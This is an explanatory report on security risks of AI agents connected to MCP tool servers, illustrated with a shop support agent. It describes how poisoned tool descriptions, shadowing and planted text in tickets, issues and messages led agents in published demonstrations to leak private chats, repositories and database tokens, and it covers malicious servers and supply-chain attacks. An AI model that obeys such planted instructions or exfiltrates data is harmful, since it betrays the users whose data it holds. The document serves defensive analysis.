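How the gateway logs in to those services matters as much as how people log in to the gateway. If it uses one administrator key for the order service, every request again appears to come from an anonymous administrator, and the service can refuse almost nothing. If it logs in to outside services under one client ID and lets anyone register a client, it can become a confused deputy, as any other proxy can. A gateway that obtains a short-lived token for each worker avoids the first problem and leaves less for an attacker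 to steal.

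## Tool descriptions and results that the model takes as instructions

A request to the orders server can carry the support worker's own token and name a valid order, yet still do what a stranger wants. Checks on tokens and arguments apply only after the model has produced a request. The model's requests depend on the text it has read, much of which comes from outside the shop.

### One stream of text

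The model reads the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the support worker's request, the ticket and the tools' results in one context window.

The host uses markers to show where the user's turn or a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But training produces only a tendency, so a sentence in a ticket could still lead to a tool call. A database placeholder, by contrast, guarantees that a value can't become part of an SQL statement. The model can't simply ignore tool results, because it needs them to answer the customer, and a request such as "Please send the invoice to my work address" could come from a genuine customer or a thief.

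Tool descriptions are even harder to treat as plain data, because their purpose is to tell the model what to do. A legitimate description might say that dates need a certain format or that another tool has to run first. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) points out that clients usually pass descriptions to the model without validating them, and that MCP doesn't require validation. A malicious description can manipulate the model in the host before the server that runs the tool receives any call.

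### Where the hostile text can sit

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated it with a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's machine, including a login key, and pass their contents in an extra argument. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the full argument, so the key wasn't visible.

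A hostile description can also change how the agent uses a different server's tool, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and to a malicious server whose tool description told the model to send all email to the attacker's address. Cursor did so, even when the user had named a different recipient. In the shop, the currency converter's description could make the agent send replies meant for customers to an attacker. The email server would receive correctly formed requests from a client it recognised, and the converter might never run.

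An attacker can put hostile text in a tool's result by writing something the agent will later read, such as a ticket, a web page or a chat message. The tool's server doesn't have to be malicious.

### The WhatsApp, GitHub and Supabase demonstrations

Researchers showed in 2025 how these attacks could expose private data through three popular tool servers.

| Case | Access the attacker needed | Boundary the data or instructions crossed | Way out for the data |
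|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, with a hostile server | A server that the user had installed | From one server's description to another server's tool | A WhatsApp message to the attacker |
| WhatsApp, with a hostile message | The user's phone number | From a stranger's message to the user's own account | A WhatsApp message to the attacker |
| GitHub | The ability to file a public bug report | From a public repository to private ones | A public pull request |
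| Supabase | The ability to file a support ticket | From a customer's text to a developer's database rights | A new message in the same ticket |

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to a WhatsApp server and to a second server that supplied a "fact of the day". After the user approved the second server's tool, the server replaced the tool's description with a malicious one that changed how the agent sent WhatsApp messages. The agent's next message went to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the user's own account sent the message. Sandboxing the malicious server wouldn't have helped either, because the server only supplied text.

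The researchers then removed the hostile server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This version took more work because the original text failed and the researchers had to rewrite it to look like part of the server's output. They suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to descriptions, perhaps because of training, or that results are less prominent in the context.

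Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that required no contact with the user, who had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. When the user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, the agent found one with hidden instructions. It then read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could view. The leaked details included the test user's salary and plans to move abroad.

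The case of Supabase, a database service, closely resembles the shop example. The company General Analysis imagined a developer using Cursor to list the latest support tickets. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) explains that one ticket contained instructions for the agent to read a private table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket, where the customer who had filed it could read them.

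Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer has reported a leak of this kind and denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, the database rules that limit which rows each user can see. Willison writes that the agent's account did bypass them. The two statements are compatible because the rules stayed in force but the agent used an administrative account that was exempt from them. Supabase acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case.

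In all three cases, the tools that handled the private data worked as designed. The WhatsApp server sent the message it received, the GitHub server opened a pull request for an account that had permission to open one, and the Supabase database ran valid SQL. Invariant Labs therefore says that GitHub alone can't solve the problem by patching its server.

The harm came from a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The shop's agent has all three, through its orders, tickets and email servers. None of these servers creates this danger alone, but in the GitHub and Supabase cases a single server provided all three.

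*Trivial Trojans* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a weather server gets the agent to query a banking server.

Data can also cross between servers without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (2026) planted traceable strings in agents' data and checked where they turned up during ordinary tasks. Some reached places the test's policy forbade. The shop's agent might leak data this way by pasting a customer's whole order record into an email when one line of it would answer the question. How a task moved data accounted for more of the variation in leaks than the choice of model, but this finding describes a statistical pattern in part of the data and doesn't establish a cause.

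### How often poisoned tools succeed

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 attacks, 15 times each, on three platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its default settings. The following four attacks test how the model responds to hostile text, unlike some of the others, such as intercepting network traffic.

| Attack | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
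|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection on the client side | 0% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool shadowing | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |

The success rates for indirect injection make the platforms look more resistant than the evidence supports. Yang and colleagues also report refusal rates, and they count runs that failed for unrelated technical reasons as neither successes nor refusals. OpenAI's platform had no successes and no refusals, so all 15 runs must have failed for technical reasons. On Claude Desktop, five runs succeeded, two ended in refusal and eight failed for technical reasons. Cursor refused none. The 0% success rate for OpenAI is therefore not evidence of whether GPT-4.1 can resist this attack.

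Huang and colleagues compared seven clients in November 2025. They gave each client four poisoned tools, designed to read private files, record the user's activity, display a deceptive link or run a script from the internet. They rated a client safe if it prevented the attack, partial if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and unsafe if the attack succeeded undetected.

| Client | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
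|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, by default | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In total, 16 of the 28 results were safe, seven were partial and five were unsafe. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence for this is fairly weak, because Cursor, which had the worst results, also ran a different mix of models from the other clients. The three clients that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same totals, though they fell short on different attacks.

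Much of the protection also came from the model. Five of the seven clients didn't check tool descriptions before using them, and the other two checked them only partially. The file-reading attack failed in Claude Desktop because the Claude model refused to carry it out. Such a client could lose much of its protection if a user switched it to a more compliant model.

Some individual ratings also call for caution. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from the deceptive link because, according to the researchers, their text-only interfaces couldn't display one. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed" to, which is a weaker finding than running it after an unrelated request would be.

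Tool poisoning against Claude Desktop succeeded every time in one of the two studies and never fully succeeded in the other, but the studies used different Claude models and different poisoned tools. Huang and colleagues' tools contained instructions for conspicuously harmful actions, such as reading a file of secrets, which a model can recognise more easily than a small change to an ordinary task. Success rates therefore depend on the attacks tested as much as on the product.

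These test results also date quickly. Huang and colleagues cite MCPTox, an earlier test of 20 models on 1,312 malicious cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. By November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was refusing several of Huang and colleagues' own attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since these tests, and the published rates don't measure how those models would respond. The rates also don't measure what an attacker could achieve by rewriting the text after each failure, as the WhatsApp researchers did.

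### When one agent reads another's output

In systems that divide the work among several agents, one agent can pass an attacker's instructions to another. The shop might have one agent that reads tickets and writes summaries, and another that reads the summaries, looks up orders and sends replies. A hostile ticket could lead the first agent to include the attacker's request in its summary, so the request could reach the second agent even though that agent never reads the ticket itself.

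Passing on a summary can be riskier than letting the second agent read the ticket directly. The second agent's developer may have told it to act on whatever the first agent sends, because both belong to the shop. The summary also no longer looks like a customer's message, so a filter that searches for suspicious tickets may miss it. The attack can work even if the first agent has no powerful tools.

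*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) cites earlier work in which 84.6% of attacks between agents succeeded. The paper doesn't name the models or describe the attacks, so the figure doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

Dividing the work does help if the developer restricts what the agents can pass to each other. The first agent could return only an order number and a category chosen from a fixed list, such as "late delivery". A hostile ticket could still make it return the wrong order number or category, but it couldn't pass a new instruction to the second agent. The shop would lose some flexibility, because many questions don't fit a short list.

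### Whether more servers mean more risk

In July 2025, the security company Pynt published a much-repeated estimate that the risk rises from 9% with one tool server to 92% with ten. The 9% figure, as Yosef explains in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, comes from Pynt's examination of 281 popular server set-ups. According to Pynt, 13% of them read text from untrusted sources, 72% offered a powerful action, such as running code, and 9% did both.

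Pynt estimated that a combination of two servers would include both traits 36% of the time, rising to 52% for three servers and 92% for ten. *MCP Poses Security Risks* notes that Yosef didn't disclose the formula.

A simple calculation gives lower figures. Suppose a user picks *n* servers at random from a large collection with the same shares as Pynt's. The chance that the set includes both traits, whether in one server or in two, is

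1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ

Here 0.87 is the share of servers that don't read untrusted text, 0.28 is the share without a powerful action, and 0.24 is the share with neither trait. The result is 9% for one server, 22% for two, 33% for three and 75% for ten. The figure for ten servers is nearly equal to the chance that at least one reads untrusted text, because almost any set of ten will include a powerful action. Pynt may have had a reason for its steeper curve, such as some servers being more common than others, but it hasn't published one.

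Both sets of figures describe how many combinations contain what an attack needs. They don't estimate how many users will be attacked, or how often the model would comply. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that ten plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation". Pynt itself encouraged this reading by using the term "exploitation risk". Pynt also successfully attacked some real set-ups, including one in which a crafted email led an agent to run code, but those examples don't support the percentages.

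Another figure, a 78.3% attack success rate with five servers, comes from Maloyan and Namiot but is sometimes credited to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's MCP research concerned sampling, a feature that lets a server request generated text from the host's model.

Unlike Pynt's figures, Maloyan and Namiot's are measured success rates. They connected agents to between one and five servers, one of which the attacker controlled. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one server, 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. With five servers, the attack also affected the operation of other servers 72.4% of the time. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are all old models now.

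The result applies only to a user who has already installed a hostile server, and doesn't show how likely that is. The paper also calls for some care because it says it analysed version 1.0 of the MCP specification from December 2024, but MCP identifies its versions by date and had no release that month.

The number of servers is a poor measure of risk, though the general claim that risk rises with it is plausible, because each new server can add private data, untrusted text or a way to send data out. Five servers that only read public weather data would give an attacker little to steal, while the GitHub and Supabase attacks each needed only one server. The shop would learn more by listing which of its tools hold private data, which bring in untrusted text and which can send data out.

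### Filtering hostile text

A filter is meant to catch hostile text before the model acts on it. Supabase tried wrapping query results in a warning against following any commands inside them, and tested this on weaker models that were easier to fool. It also tried using a language model to flag dangerous content. Both reduced the risk but didn't remove it, and Supabase concluded that such guardrails weren't enough.

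Yang and colleagues tested two published defences, MCIP and FAN, which stopped 17.9% and 28.9% of attacks on average. These averages cover only the 11 attacks that at least one of the defences had been able to detect, so they are generous in that respect. Results also varied a lot by platform. On Cursor, FAN reduced the success rate of client-side prompt injection from 100% to zero but had no effect on tool poisoning. With MCIP turned on, the success rate of tool shadowing on OpenAI's platform rose from 53.3% to 86.7%.

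Instructions to the model work better against accidents than against attackers. In *MCPHunt*, specific rules about where data could go cut forbidden transfers to as little as 0.3%, a 98% reduction, while generic reminders to be careful had little effect. When Maloyan and Namiot told models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, attacks across servers still succeeded 47.2% of the time, down from 61.3%. This is probably because a model under attack also reads text written to override the rule.

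A filter can also inspect outgoing data. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a check that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. These secrets often have a recognisable format, so software can find them fairly reliably. The check would be much less useful against the leak Invariant Labs demonstrated, because a salary or a plan to move abroad looks like any other text.

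### Separating private data from the way out

A more dependable approach is to prevent an agent that has read untrusted text from both reaching private data and sending it elsewhere. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one GitHub repository per session. An agent that had opened a public repository's issues could then no longer read private repositories, whatever instructions the issues contained. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but developers can apply this one without a special product.

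Supabase's read-only mode stops the agent from writing stolen tokens into a ticket, which is how General Analysis extracted them. If the same agent also had an email tool, it could still send the tokens by email, and Supabase still describes prompt injection as the main concern in read-only mode. Its firmest advice is never to connect an agent to live customer data. That suits developers who are testing an application, but the shop's agent has to read real orders.

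For systems that handle private data, Supabase recommends considering CaMeL, a design that uses two models. A privileged model plans the tool calls from the user's request and never reads the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but can't call any tools. Ordinary software passes values between them and checks where each value is allowed to go. Hostile text can still make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

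Separation has a cost, which Maloyan and Namiot measured by comparing three levels of isolation between servers.

| Isolation between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking all transfers stopped most attacks but also about a third of the tasks that agents could otherwise complete. The shop's agent couldn't work under such a block, because it has to pass an order number from the ticket server to the orders server, then pass the result to the email server.

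Narrower restrictions would disrupt the shop less. The host could set the recipient of every reply to the address on the customer's account, so that neither a ticket nor another server's description could change it. This would complement the rule that limits order lookups to the ticket's customer. A developer has to work out such rules separately for each task, and they don't suit an agent meant to handle whatever the user asks.

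### Asking the user

Many clients ask the user to approve each tool call, although MCP only recommends it. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the approval dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of the recipient's name, and the message appeared to be just "Hi". The user would have had to scroll right to see the stolen chats.

Better dialogs could fix that, but they can't do much about fatigue, because people who approve dozens of harmless calls stop reading them. Invariant Labs says many users already choose "Always Allow", and Supabase recommends manual approval but warns that fatigue "will happen". Even a user who reads carefully may lack the information to decide. Someone who asked an agent to deal with open GitHub issues might expect it to open a pull request, and would have to read the whole change to notice that it included a salary.

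Approval is more useful for a few important actions than for every call. The shop could let the agent look up orders without asking and require approval only before it sends an email. The dialog would show the full text and the recipient's name, with a warning if the address doesn't match the ticket. A support worker who knows the customer's question has a reasonable chance of noticing someone else's order in the reply.

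## Tools that change after they have been approved

The support worker approved the email server once, at installation. They can check every email before the agent sends it and still not know whether the program sending it has changed since. A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool or server after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration included one, and attackers have since used the same approach in real attacks.

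### What the user approves

For a local server, the user approves a configuration entry, which often contains only a launcher and a package name. The setup instructions for the MCP server of FutureSearch, which sells AI research agents, give a package name but no version number. The launcher picks a version from the Python registry PyPI and downloads it with its dependencies. The user has therefore agreed to run whatever the owners of those packages have published by the time of the download.

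For a remote server, the user approves a name and a web address. The code runs on the operator's machines, where the user can't inspect it.

The user may also see the tool descriptions, but usually only once. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for protecting tool definitions, explains that clients often tie approval to a tool's name and don't recheck its full definition before each call. If the name and version stay the same, the client doesn't ask for approval again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reports that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

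### Three ways a tool can change

A **package update** can change a tool after it has been approved. The package's owner publishes a new version, and the launcher downloads it the next time the support worker opens the desktop application. The owner of a dependency can also change the tool by updating that dependency, without touching the server's own package.

The operator of a remote server can replace its code without changing its name, address or version number. A local server can change in the same way if it passes requests to an online service. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers for more than two months. Seven tools drifted from their original answers, although every server reported the same version throughout. Some drift is harmless; one of the seven tools reports current conditions, so its answers should change. The researchers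 therefore treat a changed answer as a reason to check the tool again, not as proof of tampering.

A server's registry entry can keep its name while its network address changes to point to a different machine. A client that looks up the name would then send its requests to the new machine. Companies make this change when they switch hosting providers, but an attacker who took over the entry could make it too.

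### How often registry entries change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured such changes in the official MCP registry, where anyone can list a server. In August 2026 the registry held 21,643 servers, and 8,900 of them had more than one published version. Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with those of the next.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
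|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or addresses | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% (370 servers) |

A change counts as silent if the server's description or destination changes while its identifiers stay the same. The term is a little misleading, because each of these changes came with a new version record that anyone could compare with the old one. Most silent changes only rewrote the description that people read when browsing the registry, and a rewrite may just correct a spelling mistake. The 40.6% figure is therefore a poor measure of how common rug pulls are.

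The 370 moves to a different host look more like rug pulls from the outside. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations and doesn't claim any were malicious, but neither the registry nor the user's client has the information to tell a migration from a takeover. Only about 36% of the version records list a remote address, so among servers that could have moved, the share that did is higher than 4.2%.

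None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, so the census can't show how often the definitions that models read have changed. An operator could change a definition after approval, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, without leaving any trace in the registry.

In the registry, 4,547 servers (21%) changed, and the median time to their first change was less than a day. Kraishan infers that a typical review at installation is out of date by that evening, but the median excludes servers that never changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and similarly found that about three-quarters of the servers with a long enough record never changed. The most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

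Kraishan also scanned the servers' code for weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, where the odds are the number of servers with such a finding divided by the number without one. Kraishan suspects that careless development causes both the changes and the weaknesses. The comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code, although larger projects in the census had more findings. The correlation might help a security team decide which servers to inspect first, but it doesn't suggest that a server would become safer if its developer stopped updating it.

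Past changes are also a poor predictor of which servers will change next. Bharti calculates that re-auditing the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 10% of those whose descriptions changed in the following period. About half of the new changes were in servers too new to have a history.

### Two malicious servers

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, an email service. Its developer copied Postmark's code and published 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled.

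If the shop had used this package, its developer would have received every reply to a customer, including the order details. The agent would have had no sign of a problem, because the customer would still have received the reply and the tool would have reported success. An approval dialog showing the recipient and the full text would not have helped, because the server would have added the extra recipient after the support worker clicked "allow".

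The package's name was misleading from the start. Postmark's *Security Alert* says that the company had no part in the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the developer had spent about two days building trust. These dates conflict with Koi's portrayal of postmark-mcp as a long-trusted part of developers' daily work.

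Koi's estimate of the damage is also doubtful. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and from this estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen a day. Paubox, which sells secure email, puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

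Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, describes an August 2026 campaign in which attackers used public GitHub pull requests to offer software projects a server called productivity-suite. At first the server supplied ordinary tools for formatting and summarising text. After three tool calls, it replaced its tool metadata with instructions to look for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. These instructions were already in the program, so the attackers did not have to publish an update. A reviewer who connected to the server, read its descriptions and tried one tool would have found nothing wrong.

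### What registries and hosting services check

Registries could stop some malicious servers before anyone installs them, but many do little vetting. According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, nine of the 11 registries in its trial accepted a malicious listing without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves the outcome at one registry unexplained. The trial tested only admission, so it doesn't show how many malicious listings the registries already contain. Review at admission would also have done little about postmark-mcp's hidden copy, which was absent from the first 15 versions, although checking the publisher's identity might have caught the impersonation.

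An attacker can also take over a genuine listing. Many registries hold only a link to code on GitHub. If the account behind the link no longer exists, someone else may be able to claim its name and supply different code. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found listings open to hijacking in four registries. They also found that some developers' published configurations contained access tokens, which a stranger could use to alter a genuine server.

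In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a registry that also runs servers for its customers. The system that built submitted servers could expose files from Smithery's own machines, including one that held a credential with far more access than it needed. An attacker with that credential could have run code in more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers, and collected the keys that users sent to them.

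Smithery fixed the flaw within two days of GitGuardian's report, and GitGuardian knows of no evidence that anyone exploited it. An attacker could have used it to alter thousands of servers at once. Users would have had nothing to compare, because no developer would have published an update and no address would have changed.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The most far-reaching case began with a security tool. Trivy is an open-source scanner, maintained by Aqua Security, that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a new release, and LiteLLM, the model gateway, was one of them. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) and later reports give this sequence:

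1. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy's build system. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some.
2. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed the code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy on GitHub.
3. On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI.
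4. On 27 March, two malicious versions of another package, telnyx, followed.

The altered trivy-action stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Projects that had chosen an older, trusted version label still received the malicious code.

The evidence that the attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy is strong. In March, Dholakia and Jaffer wrote only that they believed Trivy was the origin. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 2 April, states that the malicious releases of LiteLLM and telnyx followed the exposure of a token through Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) places both compromises in the same campaign.

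Dholakia and Jaffer say the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate because it runs the registry. It compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned, meaning they took the newest version instead of a fixed one. Automated builds probably inflate the download count, as they do LangChain's.

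One of the affected machines belonged to an engineer at FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how Cursor started the company's own, mostly disused MCP server. The server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version, so the launcher fetched a malicious release published only minutes earlier. The malware was meant to steal credentials quietly, but a bug made it start copies of itself until the computer froze.

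The engineer investigated with Claude Code and reported the package to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) also notes that LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no matching release, a sign that someone had bypassed the project's normal process. FutureSearch reports minimal damage and no leak of user data.

This happened without any model following a hostile instruction. FutureSearch has since moved its MCP server to its own infrastructure, so a bad dependency in the server can no longer run on users' machines. Users now have to trust FutureSearch to control what the remote server runs.

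### An approval tied to a name

Until July 2025, Cursor's approval prompt for MCP servers covered only the first version of an entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied approval to the entry's name and ignored later changes to its command.

Software teams often share a project folder through Git, and that folder can include Cursor's MCP configuration. A team member could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then change the command. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's machine without requiring new approval, and would run it again each time the colleague opened the project. The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or a way to edit files on the colleague's machine, which makes the flaw most useful to an insider or someone with a stolen account. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability*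 (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136* lists 8.8.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, less than two weeks after the report. Charikov and colleagues tested the fix and found that any edit to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt.

A prompt triggered by edits to the configuration file covers changes to that file, but not changes to the code a server runs. The launcher could download the malicious LiteLLM without any change to FutureSearch's entry in Cursor, so the prompt would not have appeared. It also would not appear when a remote operator replaces a server's code.

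Asking users for approval after every edit, even an added space, may also worsen the habit of approving without reading. Invariant Labs and Supabase warn of this habit from experience, but neither measured how often people accept a harmful change. Showing the old and new commands side by side would at least make a meaningful change easier to spot.

### Pinning and signatures

Pinning software means fixing it to one exact version, so that it changes only when someone decides to update it. In the LiteLLM case, users of the official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole gateway, were unaffected because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

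A version number is a weak pin if its owner can change what it refers to, as the Trivy case shows. A stronger pin uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If someone changes the file, the hash no longer matches. PyPI recommends lock files, which list every dependency with its hash, and warns that a plain list of names and version numbers isn't enough. For GitHub, Aqua similarly recommends pinning to the full hash of a commit, which is a saved state of the code.

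What to pin depends on what might change.

| Case | What changed | What stayed the same | What would have revealed or blocked the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | The package's code | The name and the tool's apparent behaviour | A pinned version or hash |
| productivity-suite | The tool metadata | The program | Comparing the metadata with the approved copy |
| FutureSearch's server | A dependency | The configuration entry | A lock file covering dependencies |
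| trivy-action | The code behind a label | The version label | A pinned commit hash |
| Smithery, if exploited | The code on the host | The name and address | Nothing a client could pin |

A client that stored a hash of each tool description would have caught productivity-suite but probably not postmark-mcp, which could secretly copy emails without changing its description. Pinning the program's code would have caught postmark-mcp but not productivity-suite. A careful client would do both for local servers. For remote servers, it can pin the descriptions and the address, but the operator can still change the code.

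Digital signatures can show who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. They could have helped in the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. PyPI encourages projects to publish through their own build systems, which can attach a signed statement of where a release came from. A missing statement would then be a warning, provided users or their software checked for it.

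Signatures offer less protection against a dishonest publisher or a compromised build system. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as the first 15 versions. In the Trivy case, the attackers triggered the project's own release system, so proof that the malicious program came from that system would have been accurate but misleading. GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside trivy-action's altered labels. Aqua suggests the attackers may have locked the labels after changing them.

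*ETDI* would extend such protection to tools by linking their definitions to OAuth, the login standard MCP already uses, and adding rules about what each tool may do. This would make the provider's identity harder to fake. But a provider who turned malicious would still have a genuine identity, so the user would also need to know what had changed.

### Asking again and waiting to update

Kraishan recommends that registries store tool definitions and publish the differences between versions, and that a server's move to a different host require new consent. Few servers move, so this consent prompt would be rare. But the support worker might not know whether a new host is legitimate, so the shop would do better to send the question to whoever manages its software.

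Asking users to approve every change to a description would be more tiring. Bharti found that 11.9% of registry entries in a typical group changed within 30 days. A user with ten such servers would see about one change a month on average, and someone with a very active server would see many more. The registry doesn't record tool descriptions, so they may change at a different rate. Clients could reduce the burden by asking only when a tool gains a new ability or a description refers to another server's tools, though software can't always recognise such changes.

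Another approach is a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores any release younger than a set age, such as three days. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx within four hours of upload, so a three-day cooldown would have kept both out. Willison (2026) calls cooldowns probably the best current defence, in the hope that someone else spots the malware first. That person may be a victim, as at FutureSearch, or a researcher who scans new packages. PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically after reports from people it already trusted.

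A cooldown fails if it takes longer to discover that a release is malicious than the cooldown lasts. ThaiCERT warned about postmark-mcp two weeks after the malicious version came out. Waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers reportedly began exploiting one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine cooldowns with software that watches for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

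A pinned server also misses security fixes until someone updates the pin. In March, Dholakia and Jaffer advised LiteLLM users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or wait for a later verified release. This was sensible during the attack, but the gateway flaw that CISA listed as exploited in June was fixed only in version 1.83.7. An operator who stayed on 1.82.6 would have avoided the malware but remained exposed to that flaw. The shop therefore needs someone to follow security notices for each pinned server and to test and install the fixes.

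## What agent logs record and what they leave out

If a tool server causes harm despite careful pinning and patching, the organization using it has to work out what happened using only what its software recorded. Most of those records exist for purposes other than investigation.

A debugging trace shows a developer how one run unfolded. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LangSmith, a tracing tool that divides a run into nested steps, such as model calls and tool calls, and stores text like the user's question and the model's messages. An application log helps operators keep a program working, so it mostly contains errors, slow requests and restarts. An audit log has to settle a dispute months later, possibly against the people who run the system, so it must be complete and nobody should be able to change it unnoticed.

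A trace can hold far more detail than an audit log and still be poor evidence. Developers may turn tracing off, keep traces for only a sample of runs or delete old traces. Traces also tend to stop at the edge of one application, as *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) points out. The shop's trace would cover the framework but probably not the database or the email service.

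### Five records of one email

Suppose the customer who asked about order 4471 receives a reply with the name and address from order 4417, which belongs to someone else. The model may have swapped two digits, the ticket may have contained hidden instructions, the orders server may have returned the wrong record, or the email server may have changed the message after the support worker approved it.

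The shop can look in five places. Settings vary, but a typical installation would record roughly the following.

| Record keeper | What it normally records | What its record can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The account charged and, if the provider stores them, the text sent to the model and its reply | Whether the framework carried out the model's request |
| Framework | With tracing on, the model's requests and the tools' results | What happened inside each tool server |
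| Orders server | Often nothing, or only the time and the tool's name | Who asked, and which order came back |
| Database | The login used, the time and perhaps the query | Which worker or ticket led to the query |
| Email service | The sending account, the recipient and the time of delivery | Which program used the account |

These records would confirm that the email went out. They could still leave the shop without answers to these questions:

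- Who asked? The host knows which worker was using it, but the database and the email service may see only the agent's account.
- What had the model read? Only the trace or the provider's copy can answer this. If neither exists, the shop can't tell a swapped digit from a hidden instruction.
- Which version of the tool ran? The tool's name may be the same as on the day of approval even if its code is not.
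- Whose authority did the call use? That depends on the credential.
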